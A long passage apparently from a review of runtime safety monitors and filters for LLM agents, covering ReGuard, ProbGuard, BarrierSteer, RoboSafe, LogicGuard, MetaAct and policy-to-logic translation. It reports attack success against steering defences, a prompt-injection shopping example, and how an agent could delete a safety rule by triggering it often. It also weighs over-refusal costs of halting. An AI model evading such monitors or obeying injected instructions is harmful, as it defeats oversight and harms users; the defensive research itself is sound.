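Standard reinforcement learning can't solve this equation directly, because repeated updates don't necessarily converge on an answer. Pandya and colleagues therefore train on a version with a discount γ between 0 and 1:

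Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), V(z′) }

Suppose γ is 0.9, the next margin is 2 and the best future value is −1. The score is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7, and the filter rejects the action. A filter that checked only the next state would have allowed it, since a margin of 2 is safe.

Discounting can also make the filter miss distant failures. Suppose the car is heading for the same failure from further away, with no means of escape and a margin of 2 at every step until then. The score is −0.43 one step earlier, −0.19 two steps earlier and +0.03 three steps earlier, where the filter lets the agent continue although failure is already unavoidable. With a discount of 0.99, which the researchers used for driving, the score is positive only when the failure is more than about 40 steps away. Their simulated track takes about 18 decisions to drive, so the discount probably did little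 harm there.

The trained filter, ReGuard, is a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model. It reads a text description of the situation, and its scores for possible next tokens serve as the values Q. The same model therefore acts as both monitor and fallback. Training the driving version took 66 hours on one graphics card.

### Driving past two obstacles

In the driving simulation, a car moves at a constant 10 metres per second, and every half second the agent chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car can't brake, so the agent can't refuse to choose. For this task, the researchers changed the equation so that a score is positive only if the car can still reach the end of the track safely, which means ReGuard can also drive by itself.

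In the first test, each fallback policy drove the whole way. The researchers compared ReGuard with a "privileged" filter, trained in the same way but given the car's exact position as numbers. They also trained two "myopic" policies on judgements of single actions, and prompted five general language models to do the same task without training them for it.

| Fallback policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
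|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic, judged against the privileged policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic, judged by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.3–23.4% | 70.2–76.8% |

ReGuard, a tiny model trained on consequences, did much better than far larger models without that training. However, it had trained on this track, whose two obstacles never move, and the larger models had not. Newer models, or GPT-5 with more time to reason, might also do better. The two myopic policies are a fairer comparison because they started from the same small model and differed only in what judged the actions. Using a language model as the judge instead of the privileged policy nearly halved the success rate.

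As a monitor, ReGuard closely matched the privileged filter in identifying which situations were still safe. Its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.99, while the best prompted model scored 0.78. But ReGuard was too lenient with individual actions. It approved 99% of those from which its own fallback could recover, but also 44% of those from which it couldn't. Pandya and colleagues explain that ReGuard overestimates how well its fallback can recover. GPT-5 was too strict, catching 92% of the unsafe actions but approving only 2% of the safe ones.

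The second test used ReGuard as a filter for three open-weight agents of increasing size, without retraining it for any of them. All three reached the goal more often with ReGuard than with any rival guardrail. The researchers modelled one rival on Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, and trained it on 200,000 examples to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. It stopped the run whenever it predicted one. This rival had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation allowed a moving car to stop instantly. With this rival, the agents reached the goal no more often than without a guardrail.

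Giving this classifier a fallback policy barely helped, even when the fallback was the myopic policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own. The classifier detected danger only one step ahead, when it was often too late to steer away. This is the best evidence in the paper for training the monitor and the fallback together. The Simplex architecture follows the same principle by switching controllers while the backup can still recover.

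The transfer between agents is expected, because ReGuard, like other runtime assurance, doesn't depend on how the agent works. All three agents drove on the track where ReGuard was trained, so the test doesn't show whether it would work on another road.

### Shopping and advising a driver

In the shopping test, the agent has to get a cart of up to ten items below a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training, while three smaller Llama models each succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to show reliably which models are better. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B used all five removals while more expensive items were still in the cart. ReGuard and GPT-4o removed the same five items, but only GPT-4o removed the most expensive one first.

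This task differs from the purchasing example, where the agent must keep a balance above a floor. A cart that starts over budget already has a negative margin, so no choice of actions can keep it safe throughout. The test therefore counts only the final total and measures whether the agent can get back to safety before a deadline.

The third experiment used the driving track again, but ReGuard gave its advice in English to a driver played by another language model, Llama 3.1 8B. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and otherwise did the opposite. When ReGuard gave advice at every step, the driver without special instructions succeeded 84.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% when the untrained base model gave the advice. The driver that followed only urgent advice succeeded 53.3% of the time with ReGuard and 42.9% with the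 base model.

ReGuard helped more when it gave advice only if the driver's intended action scored badly. Compared with no advice, this reduced the ordinary driver's failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%, and that of the driver who needed urgency from 67.8% to 57.1%. These results mainly measure persuasion, because ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action. ReGuard also intervened at 62% of steps for the first driver and 72% for the second. A person who received urgent warnings that often would probably start to ignore them, which the simulated driver could not learn to do.

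### Why a learned value proves nothing about the worst case

If V were exact, the filter would have the same proof as a reachability filter. But ReGuard only estimates V from simulated runs, and an error that raises a score from just below zero to just above it turns a rejection into an approval. Pandya and colleagues say that they offer no formal guarantee. Their privileged filter is also a trained approximation, so its failures include its own mistakes as well as runs where failure was unavoidable from the starting position.

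Averaging also weakens the filter when the same action can have different results. The filter could approve a piece of advice because its average result is acceptable, even though some drivers would ignore it and crash, much like the purchase that broke the rule only if a bill arrived. More training would not correct this, because the average is the correct solution to the equation. The simulated car itself always responds to a steering command in the same way, so averaging can't explain ReGuard's failures when it drove alone.

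Developers could instead test the finished filter on fresh runs and calculate a bound on its failure rate. Pandya and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method for deriving such bounds. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses logs of an agent's past runs to build a filter meant to keep the probability of an unsafe outcome below a chosen ceiling during a task of limited length, for any agent that respects the filter. One test applies a filter built from a scripted agent's logs to that agent and three open-weight language models. A ceiling on probability is weaker than a worst-case proof, and a ceiling calculated from logs can be wrong if the tools start to behave differently.

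ReGuard also needs a simulator that reliably shows whether harm occurred. The filter learns a single rule and has to be retrained if that rule changes.

### Estimating the chance of a violation from recorded runs

A filter can also predict harm by counting what happened in earlier runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination of facts to another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

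Suppose that when the robot is away and the stove is on, it returns on the next step with probability 0.6, stays away with probability 0.3 and exceeds the time limit with probability 0.1. If returning ends the danger, the probability p of an eventual violation satisfies

p = 0.1 + 0.3p

so p is about 0.14, and the robot stays safe with probability 0.86. If the developer has set a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard intervenes although nobody has broken a rule yet. It can halt the agent, or add a warning to the prompt and let the agent reconsider.

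ProbGuard's developers tested it on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, using 30 recorded runs of each task to build the chain.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

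These results support the case against relying on refusal alone. Warning the agent at a threshold of 0.9 led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than halting it at 0.5. Halting at 0.9 was the safest setting, but the agent completed about a sixth as many tasks as it did without a monitor. However, the agent can ignore a warning, unlike a halt.

Like AgentSpec's, the driving tests used Apollo rather than a language model agent. They covered seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe runs. Its warnings came up to 15.84 seconds before the violation, but in three of the seven scenarios they came less than a second before. The paper also reports warnings of up to 38.66 seconds at a threshold of 0.7, but at that setting ProbGuard raised an alarm on every safe run, so the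 extra warning time is of little use. Even at 0.5, the false alarm rate was 75%.

ProbGuard's developers also calculated how many runs they would need to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. A weaker guarantee for driving would need between 185 and 1,016. The tests used 30 runs per task or scenario, too few for either guarantee.

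The statistical guarantee covers errors in counting but not a poor choice of facts, so more runs would not help if the chosen facts left out something important. For example, a robot that has gone to answer the door and one that has gone to carry in a week's groceries might both count as "stove on, robot away", although the second will probably be gone much longer.

### Steering a model while it writes

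Some researchers apply the same ideas inside the model, treating each token as an action. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a filter that scores possible next tokens by the expected safety of the text that would follow and removes those that score badly. The filter is guaranteed to make the output safer on average, with a limit on how often it intervenes unnecessarily, but an individual answer can still be harmful.

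*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses control barrier functions instead. For each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The researchers collected hidden states from safe and harmful answers and trained small networks to tell the two kinds apart. Each network gives a score b, which is meant to be zero or positive for safe text and negative for harmful text. When the score falls below zero, their system, BarrierSteer, makes the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies the barrier inequality.

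When the score is already negative, that inequality requires a minimum rate of recovery. In the main tests this rate, α, is 0.01, so the correction has to raise a score of −2 by only about 0.02 on that step. The theorem guarantees only a slow return to what the trained networks classify as safe, so the evidence for BarrierSteer comes mostly from experiments.

Tran and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 80 harmful behaviours that were not in the training data. They used nine known attack methods, which they had also used to produce the training data, and a tenth that adapts to the defence. The table gives results without and with BarrierSteer.

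| Model | Known attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28% → 32% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

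BarrierSteer stopped nearly all of the familiar attacks, but the adaptive attack still worked about half the time on Gemma, with large differences between repeated runs. The paper's claim that BarrierSteer preserves the models' usefulness is roughly true for three of them, but Qwen2 solved only about half as many maths problems as before.

Stronger steering largely brings back the refusal problem. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.3 on Qwen2 cut the success of adaptive attacks from 24.8% to 1.3%, but the model then refused about 70% of harmless prompts. The method has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 2.4 milliseconds per correction compared with at least 140 for SaP, the closest earlier method. The tests cover harmful answers in chat rather than agents' actions.

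An ordinary barrier function keeps a score from crossing the boundary but lets it come as close as it likes. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, try to keep a minimum distance ε from the boundary as well. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as the distance h shrinks towards ε:

V(h) = log( h / (h − ε) )

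V is a penalty that rises as the distance h shrinks. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 0.69 at h = 0.2 and 2.4 at h = 0.11. The filter steers the text so that the penalty falls whenever h is below a target distance. Singh and colleagues prove that h then never falls below the target, or below its starting value if that was smaller. The proof treats the model as a system that changes continuously, and it assumes that the toxicity score is smooth and that the filter can change the first token's representation by any amount. It applies only while the text stays in a region where such changes affect the score.

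Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a toy transformer, the type of network behind language models, with two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. The text never crossed the boundary, but in two trials (1.3%) it came closer than ε. The proof rules this out for continuous corrections, but the simulation applied them in separate steps, which they consider a plausible cause. The new filter's corrections were also about 56 times as large on average as the ordinary filter's. When an adversary disturbed the corrections, the text crossed the boundary in 18% of trials at the lower of two reported levels of disturbance and 65% at the higher, compared with 55% and 78% for the ordinary filter. Singh and colleagues make no claim about the safety of deployed language models.

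## Tests of feedback loops: replanning after a violation and learning new rules

When a monitor rejects an action, it can return the reason to the agent, which then plans again. A slower feedback loop uses completed runs to change the rules. For example, if a household robot is about to turn on a microwave with a fork inside, the monitor rejects the action because of the fork, and the robot takes the fork out first. If the monitor lacks that rule, a program can add it after reading the logs of runs in which the robot damaged a microwave. In tests, specific reasons have helped agents finish more tasks. Learned rules have also prevented many mistakes, but these were mostly wasted or invalid steps rather than harmful ones.

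Both feedback loops were first developed to help agents complete tasks. Inner Monologue gave a robot's planner feedback from its environment. ReAct, from about the same time, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions. Reflexion, from 2023, had the model write down lessons from failed attempts and read them before trying again. In all three, the feedback is text in the prompt, which the model can ignore.

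### Checks that look back and ahead

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard for household robots. A vision-language model, separate from the one that plans, checks each action before the robot carries it out. It writes its checks as executable Python predicates, similar to those in AgentSpec. For example, a predicate can test whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer.

One check covers the robot's recent steps. At the start of the task, the guard model infers from the instruction which actions depend on each other. It can require one action before another, such as removing the fork before turning on the microwave. It can also require a follow-up action on the next step or within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove. If the robot breaks one of these conditions, the guard inserts the missing action, and the robot then returns to its plan.

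The other check predicts what the proposed action would do in the current scene. The guard model lists the visible objects and their properties, then retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory of safe and risky actions. It uses these cases to write predicates for the new action, and blocks the action if any predicate detects a risk. Python evaluates the predicates reliably, but the guard model can make mistakes when it writes them or describes the scene. For example, if it doesn't detect a fork in the microwave, the check will let the agent turn the microwave on.

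The developers tested RoboSafe in a household simulator with three agents based on GPT-4o. The table shows averages across the three agents. ThinkSafe is a competing guard that uses a model to judge each action.

| Measure | No guard | AgentSpec | ThinkSafe | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tasks carried out | 84.1% | 66.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Long tasks with a safe plan | 10.0% | 9.3% | 6.0% | 36.7% |
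| Ordinary tasks completed | 96.2% | 91.2% | 24.1% | 89.0% |

RoboSafe prevented nearly all the immediate hazards and lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by about seven percentage points. ThinkSafe was almost as good at stopping hazards but made the robot nearly useless. The abstract reports a 36.8% reduction in risk compared with leading rivals, but this figure is hard to interpret because *RoboSafe* doesn't show how its developers calculated it.

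Only the result for long tasks tests the backward check. RoboSafe more than tripled the share of these tasks with a safe plan, but almost two-thirds still had none. RoboSafe started with eight examples from the training portion of the same benchmark, so it had some preparation for these hazards. AgentSpec again did much worse in a rival team's test than in its developers' own, this time with both tests using the same benchmark.

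RoboSafe stopped a real robot arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block onto a figure lying below. These were two demonstrations rather than a measurement. The ablations (tests that change or remove one part of a system) varied only the guard model and a memory retrieval setting. They never switched off replanning, so they can't show how much replanning contributed.

### How much the reason helps

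*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback more directly. Its monitor tracks which records a tool call's arguments came from. If a user asks to buy the same shirt again and an advertisement tells the agent to buy diet pills, the monitor can block the purchase because the product didn't come from the user's order history.

One experiment compared three responses to a rule violation while keeping the rules the same. It used a single model, Qwen3 235B, on AgentDyn, a benchmark with hidden instructions in shopping, coding and everyday tasks. All three responses reduced successful attacks to about zero. Compared with no defence, ending the run at the first violation lowered task success by 36.2 points, a generic message that the agent had violated a security policy lowered it by 10.5 points, and a specific message raised it by 6.5 points.

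The specific message tells the agent which condition failed and where to get the right data. It explains the violation but also supplies part of the answer, "buy the shirt from the order history". A language model had written the policies for each task from the user's request, so the message partly repeats that request to an agent that an attack has just distracted. In the earlier AgentDojo comparison, repeating the user's request in the prompt helped GPT-4o complete more tasks, even without an attack. Testing a message that explained the violation without restating the task would show how much the explanation itself helps.

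Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, found a similar benefit in household robots. Their verifier derives its explanation from a logical proof, for instance that the pot is metal and the microwave is on, so the pot could spark. With explanations, the planner completed 77.3% of tasks, compared with 63.4% when the verifier only rejected plans. Explanations also reduced the share of safe tasks that the system wrongly gave up on from 33.0% to 20.2%. Neither version carried out a hazardous action, but the researchers had checked the scene descriptions by hand, so the verifier never worked from a misidentified object.

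Many rounds of correction seem unnecessary in these tests. The planner needed 1.1 corrections on average, and a simpler planner that received the diagnosis without the full loop completed 76.8% of tasks.

Replanning also gives an agent extra attempts, which could raise its success rate even if the feedback messages were useless. *From Semantic Decisions to Feasible Trajectories* (2026) separates the two effects in a parking system by keeping the limit on attempts the same. Feedback from earlier failures raised the share of successful runs from 68.4% to 84.2%. One message identified a specific fault for the planner to correct, which was that the car's front overhang had swept into the corner of an obstacle. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) likewise found that simplified messages lowered task success even when the system sent them to the same places. Both studies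 measured task completion, so they support feedback as a way to recover usefulness more than as a way to make an agent safer.

### LogicGuard: a critic that writes temporal logic rules

*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) combines the fast loop with a slow one. An actor, GPT-4.1 in the tests, chooses one high-level action at a time. A program checks the action against rules in linear temporal logic, and if it breaks one, the actor has to choose again. After a run, another language model, the critic, reads the whole run and proposes new rules or removes old ones.

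Each learned rule has the form

G (condition → X action)

or the same with ¬action, which forbids the named action instead of requiring it. For example, an agent in the game Minecraft that already has a wooden pickaxe may not craft another:

G (has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe)

The critic looks for actions that produced an error, wasteful steps, and states where the existing rules allowed no action. A rule's condition must have been true at some point in a recorded run, so a developer can trace it back to the data.

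On 100 simulated household tasks from the Behavior dataset, an Inner Monologue planner completed 47% alone and 72% with LogicGuard. However, LogicGuard's critic worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds, which gave the planner extra attempts, and the paper reports no baseline with equal attempts. If every attempt had an independent 47% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 85% of the time. The baseline's true figure would be lower, because some tasks are harder than others and the researchers set the models to behave almost the same way each time. Still, it is unclear how much of the 25-point gain came from the rules.

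The second test was to mine a diamond in Minecraft, with five runs per condition. Inner Monologue got the diamond in four runs and averaged 45.5 actions. With LogicGuard, it succeeded in all five and averaged 35.8 actions. SayCan, the robot planner from 2022, never made even a wooden tool by itself because it kept exploring. With rules that blocked exploration until it had the right tools, it succeeded every time.

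Inner Monologue's share of failed actions also fell, from 23% to 4.5%. Gokhale and colleagues report this as a safety result, but a failed action here is something like trying to craft a pickaxe without the materials. LogicGuard can also enforce safety rules written by experts, but these tests didn't measure whether such rules prevent harm.

### MetaAct: a restricted template and a test before use

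LogicGuard's new rules take effect immediately, whereas *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the model can write and tests each rule before it takes effect. Its main example comes from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. In some tasks, the agent has to select the thermometer before the object it will measure, and selecting the object first can end the attempt.

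The model that writes the rules fills in a template. It picks one of six rule types, such as "do A once before B" or "don't repeat an action that changed nothing", then chooses the details from a fixed menu and adds a message for the agent. A compiler turns the template into code the same way every time. This prevents the model from writing faulty code, but it also means MetaAct can't learn a rule outside the six types.

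MetaAct then replays the rule on recorded runs to see which actions it would have blocked. It accepts the rule only if all of these conditions hold:

- The rule blocks at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs.
- It blocks at most 15% of the actions that changed something, counted over the successful runs and the better failed ones.
- Its block rate in the successful runs alone is at most 10%.

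If the rule fails, the model receives examples of what it blocked wrongly or missed, and tries again for up to three rounds.

Zhao and colleagues compared these compiled rules with the same lessons written in the prompt. In ScienceWorld, the agent broke the relevant rule in 70% of runs without the lesson, 70% with the lesson in the prompt and 0% with the compiled rule. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 40%, 39% and 1%. The compiled rules raised task scores by 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop. The written lesson lowered the ScienceWorld score by 0.15.

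The scores are better evidence than the violation counts, because the researchers counted violations with the same program that enforced the rules. The violations were mistakes of order and repetition, not harmful actions. The paper also credits MetaAct with improvements on four benchmarks, but MetaAct had no rules for one of them, ALFWorld, so constraints can't explain its success there. In ScienceWorld, MetaAct produced accepted rules for only 10 of the 30 task types. On those 10, handwritten rules scored about five points higher than MetaAct's, but the results varied too much to establish a difference.

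Another test, with GPT-4.1-mini in ScienceWorld, measured the effects of blocking and feedback separately. Returning a message after each violation raised the score by 5.65 points but didn't prevent all violations. Blocking prevented them, and combining it with the message raised the score the most, by 8.63 points. This fits the results from Summers and colleagues, where blocking stopped the attacks and the message determined how many tasks the agent finished.

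Feedback to the model that writes the rules mattered less. Without examples of wrongly blocked actions, the agent scored 50.7 instead of 50.8. Omitting the replay test lowered the score to 48.4, and omitting successful runs from the evidence lowered it to 47.6. These differences are all small compared with the variation between repeated tests, in which MetaAct scored from 3.4 points below the hand-written rules to 6.8 above them.

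### Agents that keep breaking the same rule

Agents don't always correct themselves, even when told immediately and exactly why an action was rejected. When MetaAct rejected an action, it put the rule's message into the agent's next prompt and allowed two retries. The agent corrected itself in 88.1% of cases in WebShop but only 35.1% in ScienceWorld. Without a limit on retries, an agent that keeps failing to correct itself could spend the whole session proposing forbidden actions.

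Most designs therefore limit the number of retries. The system built by Wu and colleagues rejects the task after a fixed number of corrections, and asks the user for any fact the verifier needs but lacks. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a planner that also stops after a fixed number of rounds, and Agent-C limits how many times it resamples a call. An agent that reaches its limit then needs a safe way to stop.

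Alternatively, the enforcement system could repair the plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the enforcement systems it covers block the action, log it or abort the task, except for Agent-C, which can replace a single call. None writes a new section of the plan that obeys every rule and still leads to the goal. RoboSafe comes closer by inserting steps, but it doesn't prove that the repaired plan is safe.

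### Rules that fit past runs too closely

A rule learned only from failures can forbid things that successful agents also do. In an early WebShop experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a rule based on failed runs wrongly blocked 61.4% of successful runs. Giving the model successful runs as well helps it find what distinguishes the two. The replay test also helps. On held-out runs, 6.5% of accepted rules harmfully blocked useful actions, compared with 23.1% of rejected rules. But a replay can't show what the agent would have done after being blocked, or how the rule would behave in situations absent from the recorded runs.

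LogicGuard's Minecraft rules show how narrow learned rules can become. Many of them require a particular action instead of forbidding one. For example, an agent that has logs but no planks must craft planks next. Together the rules almost amount to a set of steps for getting a diamond, and they would hinder an agent with a different goal. They can also conflict. Another rule requires an agent with an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond if one is nearby. If that agent also has logs and no planks, it can't obey both rules.

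When its rules exclude every action, LogicGuard falls back on a minimal set of hand-written rules and later has the critic revise the other rules. This is a reasonable safeguard if the hand-written set covers the real dangers. The Inner Monologue tests had no such set, so the fallback would presumably have left the actor unrestricted.

Rules that work well separately can restrict an agent too much when combined. When Zhao and colleagues combined about 33 accepted rules, the share of blocked actions rose from 35% to as much as 51%. *REINS* (2026), which tests a driving system with learned rules, found that applying every rule at once made the driving less safe because the rules conflicted. Applying only the rules relevant to the situation avoided this. Learned rules can still cover cases an engineer would not think of. Replacing them with hand-written ones reduced compliance in the highway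 test from 99.6% to 93.1%.

Feedback can also cause overfitting. If a message reveals the best action in one situation, the model may write a rule that repeats it. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* avoids this by showing the model the states where its rules failed and the actions those rules allowed, but never the best action.

### Experience that loosens the rules

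Learning can also remove protection. LogicGuard deletes a rule that the actor triggers more than a set number of times, so that an overly strict rule can't trap the actor. This is sensible for a rule against crafting a second pickaxe, but it also means an agent can remove a safety rule by trying to break it often enough. The paper distinguishes safety rules written by experts from learned rules about performance, but its description of the deletion mechanism doesn't exempt the safety rules.

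Judging rules by task success has a similar problem. One of MetaAct's comparison systems discards a written lesson if, after at least three uses, the agent has succeeded in fewer than half of the tasks that used it. In WebShop, where the agent normally succeeded 22% of the time, a lesson that doubled this to 44% would still have a 59% chance of being discarded after three uses. Keeping the original lessons raised the score by 3.3 points, compared with 0.08 points when the system kept replacing them.

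A safety rule could do even worse on this test, because preventing a dangerous shortcut may lower task success. MetaAct has a similar monitor that can retire a compiled rule after four uses. Only 2 of the 23 ScienceWorld rules reached four uses, so the results don't show what the monitor would do over a longer period.

RoboSafe adds new cases to its memory as it works, instead of deleting rules. It adds a case only if the predicates run without errors, which confirms that the code works but not that the judgement was correct. If the guard wrongly approves an action, it can later retrieve that case as an example of safe behaviour. RoboSafe gives extra weight to the rarer label, usually "risky", which may reduce the effect but doesn't correct the mistake.

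Studies of agents that keep their experience as text suggest that this danger is real. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), the success rate of harmful coding requests against one agent rose from 0.6% to 20.6% after it built up a memory of strategies. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that household agents became less safe even though every stored experience came from a harmless task, and none returned to its original level of safety. A monitor that learns its rules from the same experience might change in this way too, while one with fixed rules would not.

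In Wu and colleagues' system, a language model drafts each rule from safety documents and cites the sentences it used, and an expert then accepts, corrects or rejects it. This produced 92 approved rules in two days. But the system can't learn from its own runs, which they list as a limitation. A compromise would be to let the system add restrictions automatically from experience but require a person to approve any removal. Additions would still need testing, since a new rule against touching a hot stove could prevent the robot from turning the stove off.

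## How accurately language models turn written rules into formal ones

A monitor enforces whatever formal rule it receives, so a mistake in translating the written policy affects every session. Most companies write their policies in English and have few staff who could write them in temporal logic, but language models can translate them cheaply. In tests, the models have written usable rules for familiar dangers that somebody had already described, but they do much worse on complicated requirements and on finding every relevant rule in a long document.

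### Four kinds of error

A policy might include the earlier rule that an agent must not read a customer's record before authenticating the customer, ¬read W auth, and also forbid reading the records of closed accounts. A model could mistranslate this policy in four ways.

| Error | What the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | ¬read W (auth | The formula lacks a bracket, so the monitor can't load it |
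| Meaning | G (read → F auth) | The agent can read the record first and authenticate the customer afterwards |
| Grounding | The right formula, but *auth* becomes true when the agent sends a security code | The agent can read the record before the customer has entered the code |
| Omission | The right formula for authentication and nothing about closed accounts | The agent can read the records of closed accounts |

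A parser finds the syntax error immediately, but the other three rules load and run normally. The faulty formula in the second row also blocks legitimate work because it requires an authentication after every read. An agent that authenticates the customer, reads the record and ends the session violates it.

Grounding means connecting a symbol to the thing it stands for, as RoboGuard's map has to do for construction areas.

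### Rules written by OpenAI's o1

Wang and colleagues had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, write rules for AgentSpec. The prompt described the agent and its tools and included three rules written by developers. For the code and household tests, the prompt also included a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and the researchers tested the rules on the rest.

The 25 rules o1 wrote for code caught 87.26% of the risky cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 79% of programs that human-written rules flagged in the earlier test, because that test counted only programs the agent tried to run, whereas 87.26% matches 589 of all 675 unseen cases. Some of o1's rules followed the examples too closely. For instance, a rule about deleting critical configuration files might recognise only the files and folders named in the prompt.

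The preprint reports the household result inconsistently. Precision is the share of blocked tasks that were risky, and recall is the share of risky tasks that the rules blocked. The abstract gives a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but a table labels 95.56% as the share of risky cases enforced, which would be recall. Wang and colleagues kept the abstract's wording when they published the paper at a software engineering conference in April 2026.

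The abstract seems to have swapped the labels for precision and recall, and the table is probably right, although only the underlying counts could confirm this. With 25 of the 250 risky tasks used as examples, 225 remain for the test. Blocking 215 of them gives a recall of 95.56%, while no whole number out of 225 gives 70.96%. If the rules also blocked 88 safe tasks, their precision was 215/303, which is 70.96%.

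As published, the results mean the rules missed about 29% of the hazards and rarely interfered with safe tasks. If the labels are swapped, the rules missed fewer than 5% of the hazards, but about 29% of the tasks they blocked were safe. The paper gives examples of both kinds of mistake. One rule about lit candles didn't check whether the robot was holding one. Another turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

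The researchers summarised the benchmark's hazards as ten English guidelines before o1 wrote any household rules, so this test too covers only known hazards.

For driving, o1 received no example cases and wrote six rules from traffic laws and goals. The rules prevented the violation in five of eight scenarios. Two of the failures involved traffic lights. In the third, the law set a speed limit in fog or rain, but o1's rule applied it only in the fast lane. Some of the rules that worked were crude. One makes the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle is within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusts the car's following and yielding distances.

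### Later tests with GPT-5 and Claude

*AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects an incident just after it happens, repairs the damage and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. GPT-5 wrote the detection rules, and the researchers used them without corrections. The table counts only tasks the agent carried out successfully.

| Agent | Rules | Tasks | Incidents detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 25 | 557 | 84.6% |
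| Household robot | 20 | 149 | 96.0% |
| Computer use | 25 | 44 | 88.6% |

These rates are similar to o1's, but GPT-5 had an easier job because it didn't have to express conditions in code. Each condition in *AIR* is a plain English sentence, such as "pour the liquid onto electrical appliance", and the check depends on the agent's own judgement of whether it holds. GPT-5 also wrote some rules that were too narrow or too vague. A rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave misses other dangerous objects, while "microwave may cause a fire hazard" doesn't identify a specific action. Some of its repairs were impossible, such as restoring a file that the agent had permanently deleted.

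In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into fully formal rules in Agent-C's language, and Qwen3-8B then worked as the agent under those rules. Conformance was 100% and utility was 42.11%, the same as with the hand-written rules. Compared with those, Claude's rules tended to include extra checks, which the paper describes as redundant because the rules for other tools already cover them.

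The equal utility is good evidence that the extra checks didn't hinder the agent. The conformance figure is less informative, since a bad translation would also have scored 100% if the researchers scored it against Claude's own rules. The test also used only ordinary retail tasks, in which few customers ask for a refund to the wrong account, so a missing rule against such refunds would make little difference. The 17 adversarial retail tasks would have been a harder test of the translation.

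### Benchmarks of translation into temporal logic

Translation systems score almost perfectly on older benchmarks. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) argues that these benchmarks test only the logic, not whether a system can connect its symbols to a new setting. The paper introduces VLTL-Bench, which covers three settings and supplies correct answers for each step. For the authentication rule, a system would first reduce the sentence to "no p before q". It would then connect p and q to particular events, write ¬p W q, and check the formula against sample traces. An older benchmark could give full marks for ¬p W q even if the system would have chosen the wrong event for q.

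Models score far lower when their translations must also be grounded in a given context. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) required each translation to use the context's symbols and be logically equivalent to the correct formula.

| System | Equivalent formulas |
|---|---|
| Lang2LTL | 2.1% |
| NL2TL | 6.8% |
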